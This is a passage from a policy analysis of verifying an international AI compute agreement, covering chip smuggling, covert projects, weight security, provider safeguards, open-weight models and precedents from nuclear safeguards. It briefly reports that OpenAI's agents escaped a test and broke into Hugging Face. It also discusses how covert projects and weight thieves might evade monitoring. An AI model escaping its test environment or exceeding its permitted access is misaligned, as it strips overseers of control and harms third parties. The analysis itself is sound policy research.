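1. The diversion estimate starts with public allegations about chips that left legitimate channels, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up for smuggling that nobody detected, assuming that investigators have caught about a quarter of the total. The median is 530,000.
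2. The resale estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000). It then adds chips that bypassed these sellers. The median is 700,000.
3. Epoch AI then averages simulated values from the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion.

The assumed detection rate affects the diversion estimate more than anything else, and it is mostly guesswork. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. Averaging the diversion and resale estimates also narrows the final range. Earlier estimates are similar, including 452,000 from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk's estimate and Epoch AI's resale estimate both build on work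 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet settled most of these allegations, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

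The known cases are probably skewed towards large schemes, which leave bigger gaps in the books. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, many selling dozens of chips a month. A buyer who wanted 16 chips would not have stood out. Even a close look at a large order may not reveal smuggling. One broker's $120 million order prompted Nvidia to send staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly, but the order still appears among Epoch AI's cases of smuggling.

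Smuggling on this scale could exceed even a loose tolerance. Exporters' records might list the chips as being in Malaysia or Singapore, where inspectors wouldn't find them. Unless China declared them, the gap would be almost four times the loosest tolerance of 79,000 under the low estimate of 290,000, and more than eight times that tolerance under the median estimate.

China could declare its smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so the owners would have little to fear from their own government. But American inspectors would struggle to tell whether the declaration was complete. If China declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, that would fall well within Epoch AI's range, yet as many as 1.2 million could remain hidden. The two sides would have to match serial numbers to check that each declared chip filled a specific gap in an exporter's records. This would work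 better for chips held by a large company that kept its paperwork than for chips that had passed through three brokers.

### A government that starts hiding chips early

Smugglers supply whoever pays them, but a government that expected an agreement could deliberately build a secret stock of chips before signing. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the scenario's policies competently.

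The scenario puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The range would then be 200,000 to 2.8 million, or 0.1% to 1.4% of the stock. The median was about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody later discovers the project. The scenario's branch about a covert Chinese project assumes about 500,000. The same percentages of the estimated 31 million in mid-2026 would give 31,000 to 434,000.

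Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, uses a single figure close to the top of the range. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he says the two governments should be able to trace 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the sheer size of data centres, leaving 1.5% hidden. He calls tracing existing chips only slightly harder than controlling the supply of new ones. His estimate seems optimistic given the smuggling figures. Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggled compute is about 1.4% of the world's total at the end of 2025, and its median is more than 3%. Smuggled and hidden chips aren't quite the same thing, because many smuggled chips belong to companies that might declare them, and the scenario assumes much stricter American enforcement than exists today.

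A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform about 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, six times the highest cap in the published proposals. This much hidden compute is tolerable in the scenario because the covert project is judged against the legal ones. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development, roughly 200 times as much as the covert project has. The covert project also can't easily get new chips, while the legal projects keep growing. In a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox report the conclusion that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

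This reasoning is weakest on algorithms, because legal developers would have to publish their research and the covert project could read every new idea immediately. To limit the damage, the two governments would steer developers towards progress that comes from adding compute, which a covert project can't copy. Under these assumptions, Alexander reports, the hidden AI would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI). The scenario also projects that by 2040, lie detectors and better monitoring of data centres would allow high confidence that no covert project existed.

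One reader asked why a covert project would need ten years or more to do one year's work, since the agreement takes effect only about a year before racing developers would have reached superintelligence. The reply was that the project would have far less compute. But if progress were strictly proportional to compute, a 200-fold disadvantage would turn one year into 200 years. The estimate of a little over a decade therefore depends heavily on how much the project gains from published research and how quickly extra compute stops helping, and both are hard to predict.

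Others worried about a sudden breakthrough. A human brain may need only about one petaFLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP) per second, which is less than one H100 can deliver at its peak. If somebody built AI that used compute as efficiently as a brain, a secret stock of 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be enormously powerful. One reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an online discussion, was that architectures that suddenly work far better with far less compute seem to have been rare. That is a fair point about the past, but an agreement meant to last until 2040 would give people a long time to find one.

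The AI Futures Project claims that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. Its scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. A reader of its blog objected that China would benefit anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States down. But China would get that benefit by keeping the agreement too, so it isn't a reason to cheat. A better reason for caution is that members of the AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

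The argument also fits a treaty that slows frontier development much better than one that stops it. A hidden project with 100,000 GPUs matters little while legal developers are advancing with a hundred million. Under a long halt, it might be the only project advancing, and the longer the halt lasted, the more time it would have. A treaty that stops frontier development therefore has to tolerate far fewer hidden chips.

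### Misuse and strict caps fall below the same limit

The table puts these quantities on one scale, with the needs of misuse as the previous section estimated them.

| Activity, limit or stock | H100-equivalents | Compared with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the MIRI cap on further training (10²³ FLOP) in a year | 8 | 1/1,250 |
| Running one copy of a very large open-weight model | 16 | 1/625 |
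| Reaching a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year | 79 | 1/127 |
| Running 1,000 AI agents at once | 160 to 1,600 | 1/63 to 1/6 |
| Reaching a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year | 790 | 1/13 |
| Running 10,000 AI agents at once | 1,600 to 16,000 | 1/6 to 1.6 times |
| **Smallest site that satellites reliably find, if nobody hides it** | **10,000** | **1** |
| Reaching a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year | 79,000 | 7.9 times |
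| **Largest site that a government might still hide** | **100,000** | **10 times** |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 29 to 160 times |

*Training figures assume 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per H100. The two limits in bold are the rough judgements of Koopmanschap and Barten.*

The frontier-only side is right that inspectors can't expect to find misuse by searching for buildings. The misuser's cluster of 16 chips is 625 times smaller than the detection limit of 10,000. Even if better methods lowered that limit tenfold, to 1,000 chips, the cluster would still be more than 60 times too small to find.

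Strict limits on the frontier also depend on finding small stocks, since a violator could break a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP within a year using far fewer than 10,000 H100s. Anyone who cites the difficulty of finding small stocks as a reason to leave misuse out of chip accounting therefore has to explain why it doesn't also rule out these caps. MIRI's plan to move declared clusters into monitored sites would leave fewer places to search, but it wouldn't reveal a cluster that a state never declared.

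At the assumed rate, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A single site with that many chips could break any cap much below that, and it would be too small for satellites to find reliably even if its owner made no effort to hide it. If a government can hide 100,000 chips, the figure rises to 1.3 × 10²⁷, slightly above the highest cap anyone has proposed. A frontier-only agreement would therefore also depend on chip records, informants and intelligence agencies. Its advantage is that inspectors would be looking for projects with tens of thousands of chips, thousands of times as many as a misuser needs.

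## Whether weight security, deployment safeguards and domain defences can carry misuse

Inspectors are unlikely to find the few dozen chips that misuse needs, so if chip accounting covers only frontier advancement, other controls have to deal with misuse. Weight security protects a model's weights from theft. Deployment safeguards limit what customers can do with a model that a provider serves. Domain defences protect the target of an attack, such as a hospital's software, whichever model the attacker uses. Each of these fails in some cases, but a failure supports wider chip accounting only if accounting would have done better against the same attacker.

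### Keeping weights from thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explains that the thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from them. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale.

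RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing staff or staging an armed break-in. Attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets. RAND then defined five cumulative security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
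| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

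*Condensed from RAND.*

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how high a priority a state puts on stealing the model. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each carry out more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

Developers' public commitments reach roughly SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, in which the company promised strong protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The policy covered state hackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, though Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level theft later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to stopping cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

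RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A task force that includes security staff from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre companies now wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the first draft of the task force's standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their design puts the laboratory on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the weights sit in enclaves that run only approved code and let very little data out.

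The limit on outgoing data helps by slowing theft. At 8 bits, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take up about 1.05 terabytes. A thief could copy them in 2 hours and 20 minutes at one gigabit per second, but would need 97 days at one megabit per second and more than two and a half years at a tenth of that. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme with a similar aim. It would lengthen covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years, and so help a developer move from SL3 to SL4. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and fairly painless, and others useless and a serious burden on legitimate work.

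Several parts of the SL5 plan don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that the security features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on the computer around them, and that commercial chipmakers don't design against physical attack. They are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Their isolated network also covers only development, training and internal use. A model sold to the public has to connect to the internet, and RAND wrote that companies would need more research before they could serve customers while meeting SL5. The strongest protection will therefore come first to models that outsiders can't use at all.

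Weights are harder to protect than chips. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if a chip were stolen, and the thief can make as many further copies as he likes. A terabyte of weights can be sent over a network, whereas sixteen H100s have to be physically carried out of the building. A company can also lock spare chips in a warehouse, but it has to keep weights on running servers to use them.

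The thief also needs to succeed only once. RAND estimates how feasible each method is for a single operation, so the chance of a theft over repeated attempts is higher. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one theft.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but RAND counts at least one earlier case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The lack of confirmed thefts is mildly reassuring about criminals, who tend to sell or boast about what they steal. It is much less reassuring about states, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

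Chip accounting wouldn't prevent a theft, and it would do little to stop a thief from running one copy of the model on 16 H100s. It could restrain a government that wanted to run thousands of copies of a stolen model but had few unmonitored chips. Weight security makes accounting more useful. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. They suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and watching it closely. Once a copy gets out, inspectors would again have to search for hidden chips.

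Stealing model weights also undermines a cap on frontier training, because the thief can continue training from where the developer stopped. So even a regime that ignored misuse would need weight security. It would also need some protection for research ideas, which are harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that a person can reveal some of these ideas in a brief conversation.

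### What a provider can block

A provider that runs a model on its own servers sees every request. It can refuse requests, filter answers, limit a customer's usage or close the account. Anthropic closed accounts after it detected the GTG-1002 hackers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a later case in which Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

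A provider can also restrict who may use a model, but such limits depend on everyone who has access. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to selected companies and non-profits, reportedly because it is good at exploiting software flaws as well as finding them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* recounts how a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into the model anyway and let colleagues in. They reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The lapse was serious but milder than theft of the weights, because Anthropic still held them and could shut the intruders out once it identified them.

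The fullest survey of such controls comes from Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, who examined 20 ways of governing a model while people are using it. Fifteen already have a commercial basis at one or more of four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). Ansari also judged how well each would work against different opponents:

| Opponent | Controls judged adequate (out of 20) |
|---|---|
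| Customer with few resources | 13 |
| Customer with moderate resources | 6 |
| Customer with the resources of a state | 3 |
| State that runs the model itself | 0 |

These are one researcher's judgements, not test results. A second rater checked how ready seven of the controls were for use and agreed exactly on five. Where providers differ, Ansari generally assumes the most defensive version, so everyday protection is probably weaker than the table suggests. The steep fall from 13 to 3 is still believable, since skilled users get past providers' safeguards and providers built most of these controls with casual misusers in mind.

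When someone else holds a model's weights, the remaining safeguards depend on where they run it. A person who alters an open-weight model and hosts it with a cloud company still faces any checks the company applies from outside the model. If they run it on their own machines, they avoid those checks as well.

| Control | Altered model on somebody else's platform | Altered model on private chips |
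|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Removable | Removable |
| Software around the model that limits its tools and actions | Survives if the platform controls the software | Gone |
| Separate filters, usage limits and account suspension | Survive | Gone |

*Based on Ansari's analysis of fine-tuning.*

Ansari sees more promise in methods that prove which model a computer is running, because an altered model would fail the check. But most of these methods need cooperation from whoever runs the computer, or special hardware that providers don't yet offer to customers. Ansari gives three controls partial credit even against a state that runs its own model. One is usage limits, which Ansari argues would still matter because the state would have to go through a platform to reach commercial scale. That might be true of a state that sells AI services, but hackers attacking a foreign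 power company don't need customers.

Filters also block legitimate defensive work. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that the company turned to open-weight models instead. Tightening filters against attackers can therefore leave their victims with weaker tools.

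Chip accounting would not have hindered GTG-1002, which worked through a provider's own servers. Safeguards are the better control there, even with their gaps. The comparison is closer when the misuser has private chips. Ansari then falls back on controlling the hardware itself, because there is no provider to do the filtering. Gomes similarly lists limits on "unattested workloads" (jobs that a chip hasn't proved to be permitted) as the hardware answer to large-scale misuse in biology and computer security.

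Critics of the frontier-only view can fairly cite both, but neither shows that inspectors could find the hardware, and chips that enforce such limits themselves are still some years away. Gomes also finds that no single kind of control covers every threat, which supports adding hardware measures to the other controls but not relying on hardware measures alone to stop misuse.

### When anyone can download the model

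Neither weight security nor provider safeguards can prevent misuse of open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run them without going through a provider. The value of these two controls therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

The best open-weight models don't trail the best closed ones by much in general ability. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had lagged by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

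For cyberattacks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a slightly longer lag. In July 2026, AISI reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October 2026.

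The October figure doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. The gap also moves in jumps, growing when a laboratory releases a strong closed model and shrinking when an open one catches up. A reasonable estimate for cyber skills is about half a year. Any time a developer has a model before releasing it adds to the head start.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is more reassuring in one respect, because it remained well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though it did better than GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports these results from joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart. The model also helped with the tasks without refusing, but refusals would have made little difference, since anyone with the weights could have removed them.

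A lag of half a year changes the value of weight security and deployment safeguards. Someone who steals a closed model today gains perhaps six months over someone who waits for a free download. That lead is worth a lot to an intelligence agency but might not justify the risk for a gang. A provider that restricts access to a model with strong cyber skills keeps those skills from the public only until an open-weight developer matches them. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, predicted "a Chinese Mythos" by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

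Some misusers may not have to wait the full six months. Ansari describes how a model can make up for less training by working longer on each problem, for example by making many attempts and keeping the best. A capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴. This supports critics of a loose tolerance, because a hidden stock of chips could give a misuser better results as well as more copies of the model. The figures are illustrative, and extra attempts help most when the attacker can easily tell which one worked, as when breaking into a computer.

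In other cases, there may be no hidden stock of chips. Networks such as Petals split a model across machines owned by many different people, so each machine holds only a fragment of the model. An inspector who examined one would find an ordinary graphics card.

Chip accounting can do more against open-weight models before they are trained, because training still takes a lot of compute. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang had reasons to tell investors that he needed more chips, but the shortfall he described is very large. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, which reported the remarks, argues that limiting China's chips is the best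 way to slow the spread of dangerous open models.

A cluster of 200,000 chips is much larger than the smallest cluster inspectors could hope to find. This seems to support the frontier-only side, because an agreement that monitors large training runs also controls the supply of future open-weight models. But how much it controls depends on the cap. By the earlier estimate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, its successors could use about a hundred times as much and still be released for anyone to download.

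A cap on frontier training could weaken the other controls. Closed models stay ahead today because their developers keep advancing. If an agreement stopped that advance but let everyone else train up to the same limit, open-weight models would catch up, and the safeguards on closed models would no longer keep any capability out of reach. The cap would still keep capabilities beyond it out of everyone's hands, as its supporters expect, but everything below it would eventually be free to download. A frontier-only agreement with a high cap would therefore need a separate rule on releasing weights if provider safeguards were to deal with misuse for more than a few months.

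Such a rule would meet strong opposition. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's experience that month supports that argument.

### Repairing software before attackers reach it

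If attackers will have capable models within months whatever providers do, defenders have to use those months. AI can find and fix software flaws as well as exploit them, and the restricted release of Mythos was partly an attempt to let defenders use it first. Mozilla used the model to find and patch more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Tom's Hardware notes that older models could have found many of the same flaws, though more slowly, and treats Anthropic's broader claims for Mythos as partly marketing. Even so, fixing that many flaws in a widely used browser is a solid result.

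Mozilla's case is also close to the best case, because it has skilled engineers, controls its own code and can send updates to its users. Elsewhere, known flaws can stay open for years, as RAND's catalogue of older attacks shows. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into computers through flaws that had become public between 2010 and 2012. The theft of data from LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw on an employee's home computer that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. When RAND was writing, automated scans found known security problems on about 40% of websites.

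In all these cases, the flaw was already known, and in the LastPass case a fix was available. Better AI would have helped only if it had also led to the fix being installed. A head start of four to seven months is plenty for Firefox but far too short for a hospital that takes years to replace its equipment. AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare as the gap closes, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

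Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that these neglected systems are where AI will change most. Human hackers are scarce and expensive, so they have concentrated on valuable targets or attacked widely used software with generic tools. An AI agent can tailor an attack to a small target for very little money. A criminal who only wants profit will attack whenever

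chance of success × average gain > cost of an attempt

If an attempted hack costs an attacker $1 and a success brings in $2,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 2,000 attempts. An AI agent can therefore fail almost every time and still make its owner a profit. These prices are only examples, but they show why errors by AI models, like those that hampered GTG-1002, protect a large population of weak targets less well than they protect one strong target.

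Because filters fail once attackers control the model, Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build capable hacking agents first, keep them in audited test environments, and use what they learn to train agents that can only defend. Attackers would have good reason to steal the hacking agents, and Zhuo and colleagues warn that models with restricted access can leak. Their plan therefore depends on weight security that developers are still struggling to provide. But it is hard to see how defenders could prepare for automated attacks without studying them.

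Defenders also need timely access to good models. Remler warned that American organisations may lack reliable access to AI tools that can defend them against autonomous attacks, and that the open models with coding skills comparable to those of the one Hugging Face used are also Chinese. Restricted access gives a head start only to the defenders who are granted it. Mozilla could use Mythos, but a small company that maintains the software in a water plant probably couldn't, and the criminals Zhuo and colleagues describe would target the small company.

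Chip accounting can help a little here. An attacker who wants to try every weak system in a country needs more chips or more time than one who wants to break into a single bank, so a lower tolerance would limit how quickly a hidden operation could spread. But a criminal willing to work through his targets slowly can do it with a few servers. Unlike a chip count, an installed repair also works against attackers who use declared chips, a provider's service or no AI at all.

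### Screening DNA orders

Biology has a bottleneck that computer security lacks. A person who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Many laboratories buy their DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can screen orders by comparing each one with a list of worrying sequences and checking who the customer is before shipping. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

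Screening synthetic DNA orders works only if sellers do it. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy from sellers that screen their orders. In May 2025, an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework. Rules tied to research grants also don't cover customers who pay with their own money.

The laboratory work itself may be a stronger barrier than the rules, at least for beginners. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended chemistry and biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. But in a randomised trial of 153 novices doing real laboratory work, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those who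 had only the internet.

If the groups were about equal in size, those percentages amount to four people against five. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubles a beginner's chances. The trial used models from mid-2025, and more capable ones have come out since. The result also doesn't apply to trained biologists, who have the practical skills the novices lacked and could gain more from good advice.

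The evidence that biological misuse is under control is too weak to support the frontier-only argument. The trial is somewhat reassuring about amateurs using last year's models, and screening protects against customers who buy from a careful seller. A government worried about an engineered pandemic could reasonably ask for more than that before agreeing to leave misuse to other controls.

Eight old chips were enough to train RoseTTAFold, the biological design tool, and a novice asking a chatbot for laboratory advice needs no chips of their own. Chip accounting would catch neither at any tolerance proposed so far, however badly DNA screening performs. An agreement could instead oblige its members to make every DNA seller screen its orders. Inspectors could check compliance by placing test orders for harmless sequences that a working screen should flag, which would be much easier than finding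 eight chips.

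## What nuclear, chemical and biological treaties show about tolerances and trust

Critics of a frontier-only tolerance predict that governments will stop trusting an agreement that openly allows some chips to go missing. There is no AI agreement to test this prediction against, but states have been party to weapons treaties for more than fifty years, even though some violations could go undetected. The amounts these treaties tolerated varied widely, and some of the treaties lost trust.

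### A threshold that critics called eight times too high

Nuclear safeguards come closest to having a published tolerance. In August 1994, two researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantity from 8 kilograms of plutonium to 1, and from 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium to 3. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed*, argue that the IAEA's figures were technically indefensible because weapon designers had known since about 1950 how to build a bomb with much less. They add that the threshold should be well below one bomb's worth, since a state can take a little from each of several plants.

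The IAEA's spokesman, David Kyd, conceded to the *Wall Street Journal* that the figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. The members preferred the higher figures partly because lower ones would cost more to enforce. Kyd thought the $68 million the agency spent on inspections each year could easily double.

Other experts disagreed about how far to lower the plutonium figure. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, wanted it lowered to 4 kilograms or somewhat less. Carson Mark, a former head of weapon design at Los Alamos, doubted that terrorists could make a bomb with less material and called a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". An executive at a nuclear fuel company said the real aim was to shut down the plants that extract plutonium from used fuel.

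The IAEA replied that September but did not agree to the cut. It said it had reviewed the figures repeatedly and, after considering cost and other factors, had never found enough reason to change them. It added that it was studying what a change would involve, as part of a wider plan to strengthen safeguards. A later NRDC paper, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, repeated the criticism, but the figures have stayed the same.

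This episode counts against the claim that a loose tolerance destroys trust. Respected physicists told the press that the threshold was dangerously loose, and the inspectorate more or less agreed. Nine months later, in May 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, extended it indefinitely. The extension shows that a treaty can survive a loose threshold, but it doesn't prove that the threshold did no harm, because the members had many reasons to extend the treaty and most voters had probably never heard of a significant quantity.

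Cochran and Paine also show what a stricter figure would have meant for a factory. They imagine a plant where 15 kilograms of plutonium a year get stuck in the equipment, and instruments measure the stuck material to within 10%:

uncertainty in kilograms = 0.1 × 15 × years since the last clean-out

The uncertainty reaches 7.5 kilograms after five years, so with a threshold of 8 kilograms the plant can run for about five years before inspectors become seriously concerned. With a threshold of 1 kilogram, they would have to ask for a shutdown within eight months. The plant's owner would therefore want to keep the higher threshold, but Cochran and Paine favor lowering it because over five years someone could hide the theft of several bombs' worth of plutonium within the uncertainty.

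### Plutonium plants that missed the target anyway

Large plants couldn't meet even the loose threshold. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) revisits Marvin Miller's 1990 analysis of the plant Japan planned at Rokkasho to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Measurement errors at such plants were typically about 1% of the plutonium processed, but a significant quantity was only about 0.1% of what Rokkasho would process in a year.

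The IAEA had a formula for the smallest loss that accounting alone could be expected to detect:

detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × material processed between inventories

The factor of 3.29 comes from two requirements. Inspectors wanted false alarms in no more than 5% of honest accounts, which puts the alarm level 1.645 standard errors above zero. They also wanted a 95% chance of catching a real loss, so the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard errors. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, Miller calculated that the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities.

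Chip inspectors who relied on an estimate of the total stock would have a similar problem. To detect 79,000 missing H100s among 31 million with the same confidence, their estimate would need a standard error below 0.08%. But chips are easier to count than plutonium, which is processed as powder and liquid and sticks to equipment. Each chip is a single object with a serial number, so inspectors can count the chips in a data centre exactly, and the error comes almost entirely from chips whose records are missing or false.

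For some years, the IAEA had a second, looser target based on what its instruments could achieve, but it had dropped this target by 1991. Lyman suggests that dropping it could be seen as a way of hiding "embarrassingly poor capabilities". On that reading, the published threshold was a standard that inspectors knew they couldn't meet at the biggest plants. A drafter who set a chip tolerance of 100 to satisfy critics would put inspectors in the same position.

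Lyman wants higher detection probabilities even if they bring more false alarms, and he points out that people have accepted stricter airport screening since the September 2001 attacks. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a false alarm at an airport delays one passenger, while one under a treaty leads a government to suspect another of cheating. Even at a 5% false alarm rate, twenty honest plants would produce about one such suspicion a year.

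### How the Tokai gap became a scandal

In May 1994, the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington watchdog group, revealed that about 70 kilograms of plutonium was stuck inside a fuel factory at Tokai in Japan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy* reports that the designers had expected about 1.5 kilograms in each of the 17 sealed chambers where staff handled the material. Three of the chambers together held about 43 kilograms. Japanese officials and the IAEA had known about the build-up for years and discussed it quietly.

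Almost nobody thought Japan had stolen the plutonium. Even Jinzaburo Takagi, a prominent Japanese critic of nuclear power, thought diversion unlikely. But the instrument that measured the stuck material had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, which was more than a significant quantity, so inspectors couldn't rule out a diversion from the measurements alone. The IAEA had asked the operator to cut open the chambers, and Lyman says the operator resisted until the gap became public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the gap was below 10 kilograms.

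The timing was bad for the IAEA, which was pressing North Korea to account for its own plutonium. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 3 June 1994* (1994) contains a North Korean statement accusing the agency of "double standards", saying that inspectors had made an issue of North Korea's "tiny amount" while defending Japan's far larger one. An attached letter from the Nuclear Control Institute put the Tokai gap at about nine significant quantities. North Korea left the IAEA that month.

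North Korea was looking for an excuse. More than a year before its complaint, it had announced that it would leave the NPT, and the "undeclared" plutonium it complained about was under IAEA safeguards. Still, this is the best evidence for the critics' claim that opponents will exploit any uncertainty. The gap at Tokai, in a friendly country, was several times larger than the threshold, and officials had kept it quiet. A stricter threshold would have made the gap look worse, since Tokai would have been missing 70 significant quantities by Cochran and Paine's figure.

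Large gaps kept appearing. In January 2003, Japan announced that another plant at Tokai, which extracted plutonium from used fuel, had produced 206 kilograms less than expected since 1977. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the government cut the gap to 59 kilograms three months later and blamed a calculation error. It attributed most of the rest to plutonium that had gone into waste. Lyman doubts that anyone could have known those amounts so precisely, and 59 kilograms was still more than seven significant quantities.

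At Sellafield in Britain, a pipe leaked 190 kilograms of dissolved plutonium into a containment area, and nobody noticed for months. Lyman notes that the plant's accountants spotted the loss before its safety sensors did. So careful accounting can be useful even when it can't detect the loss of enough plutonium for one bomb.

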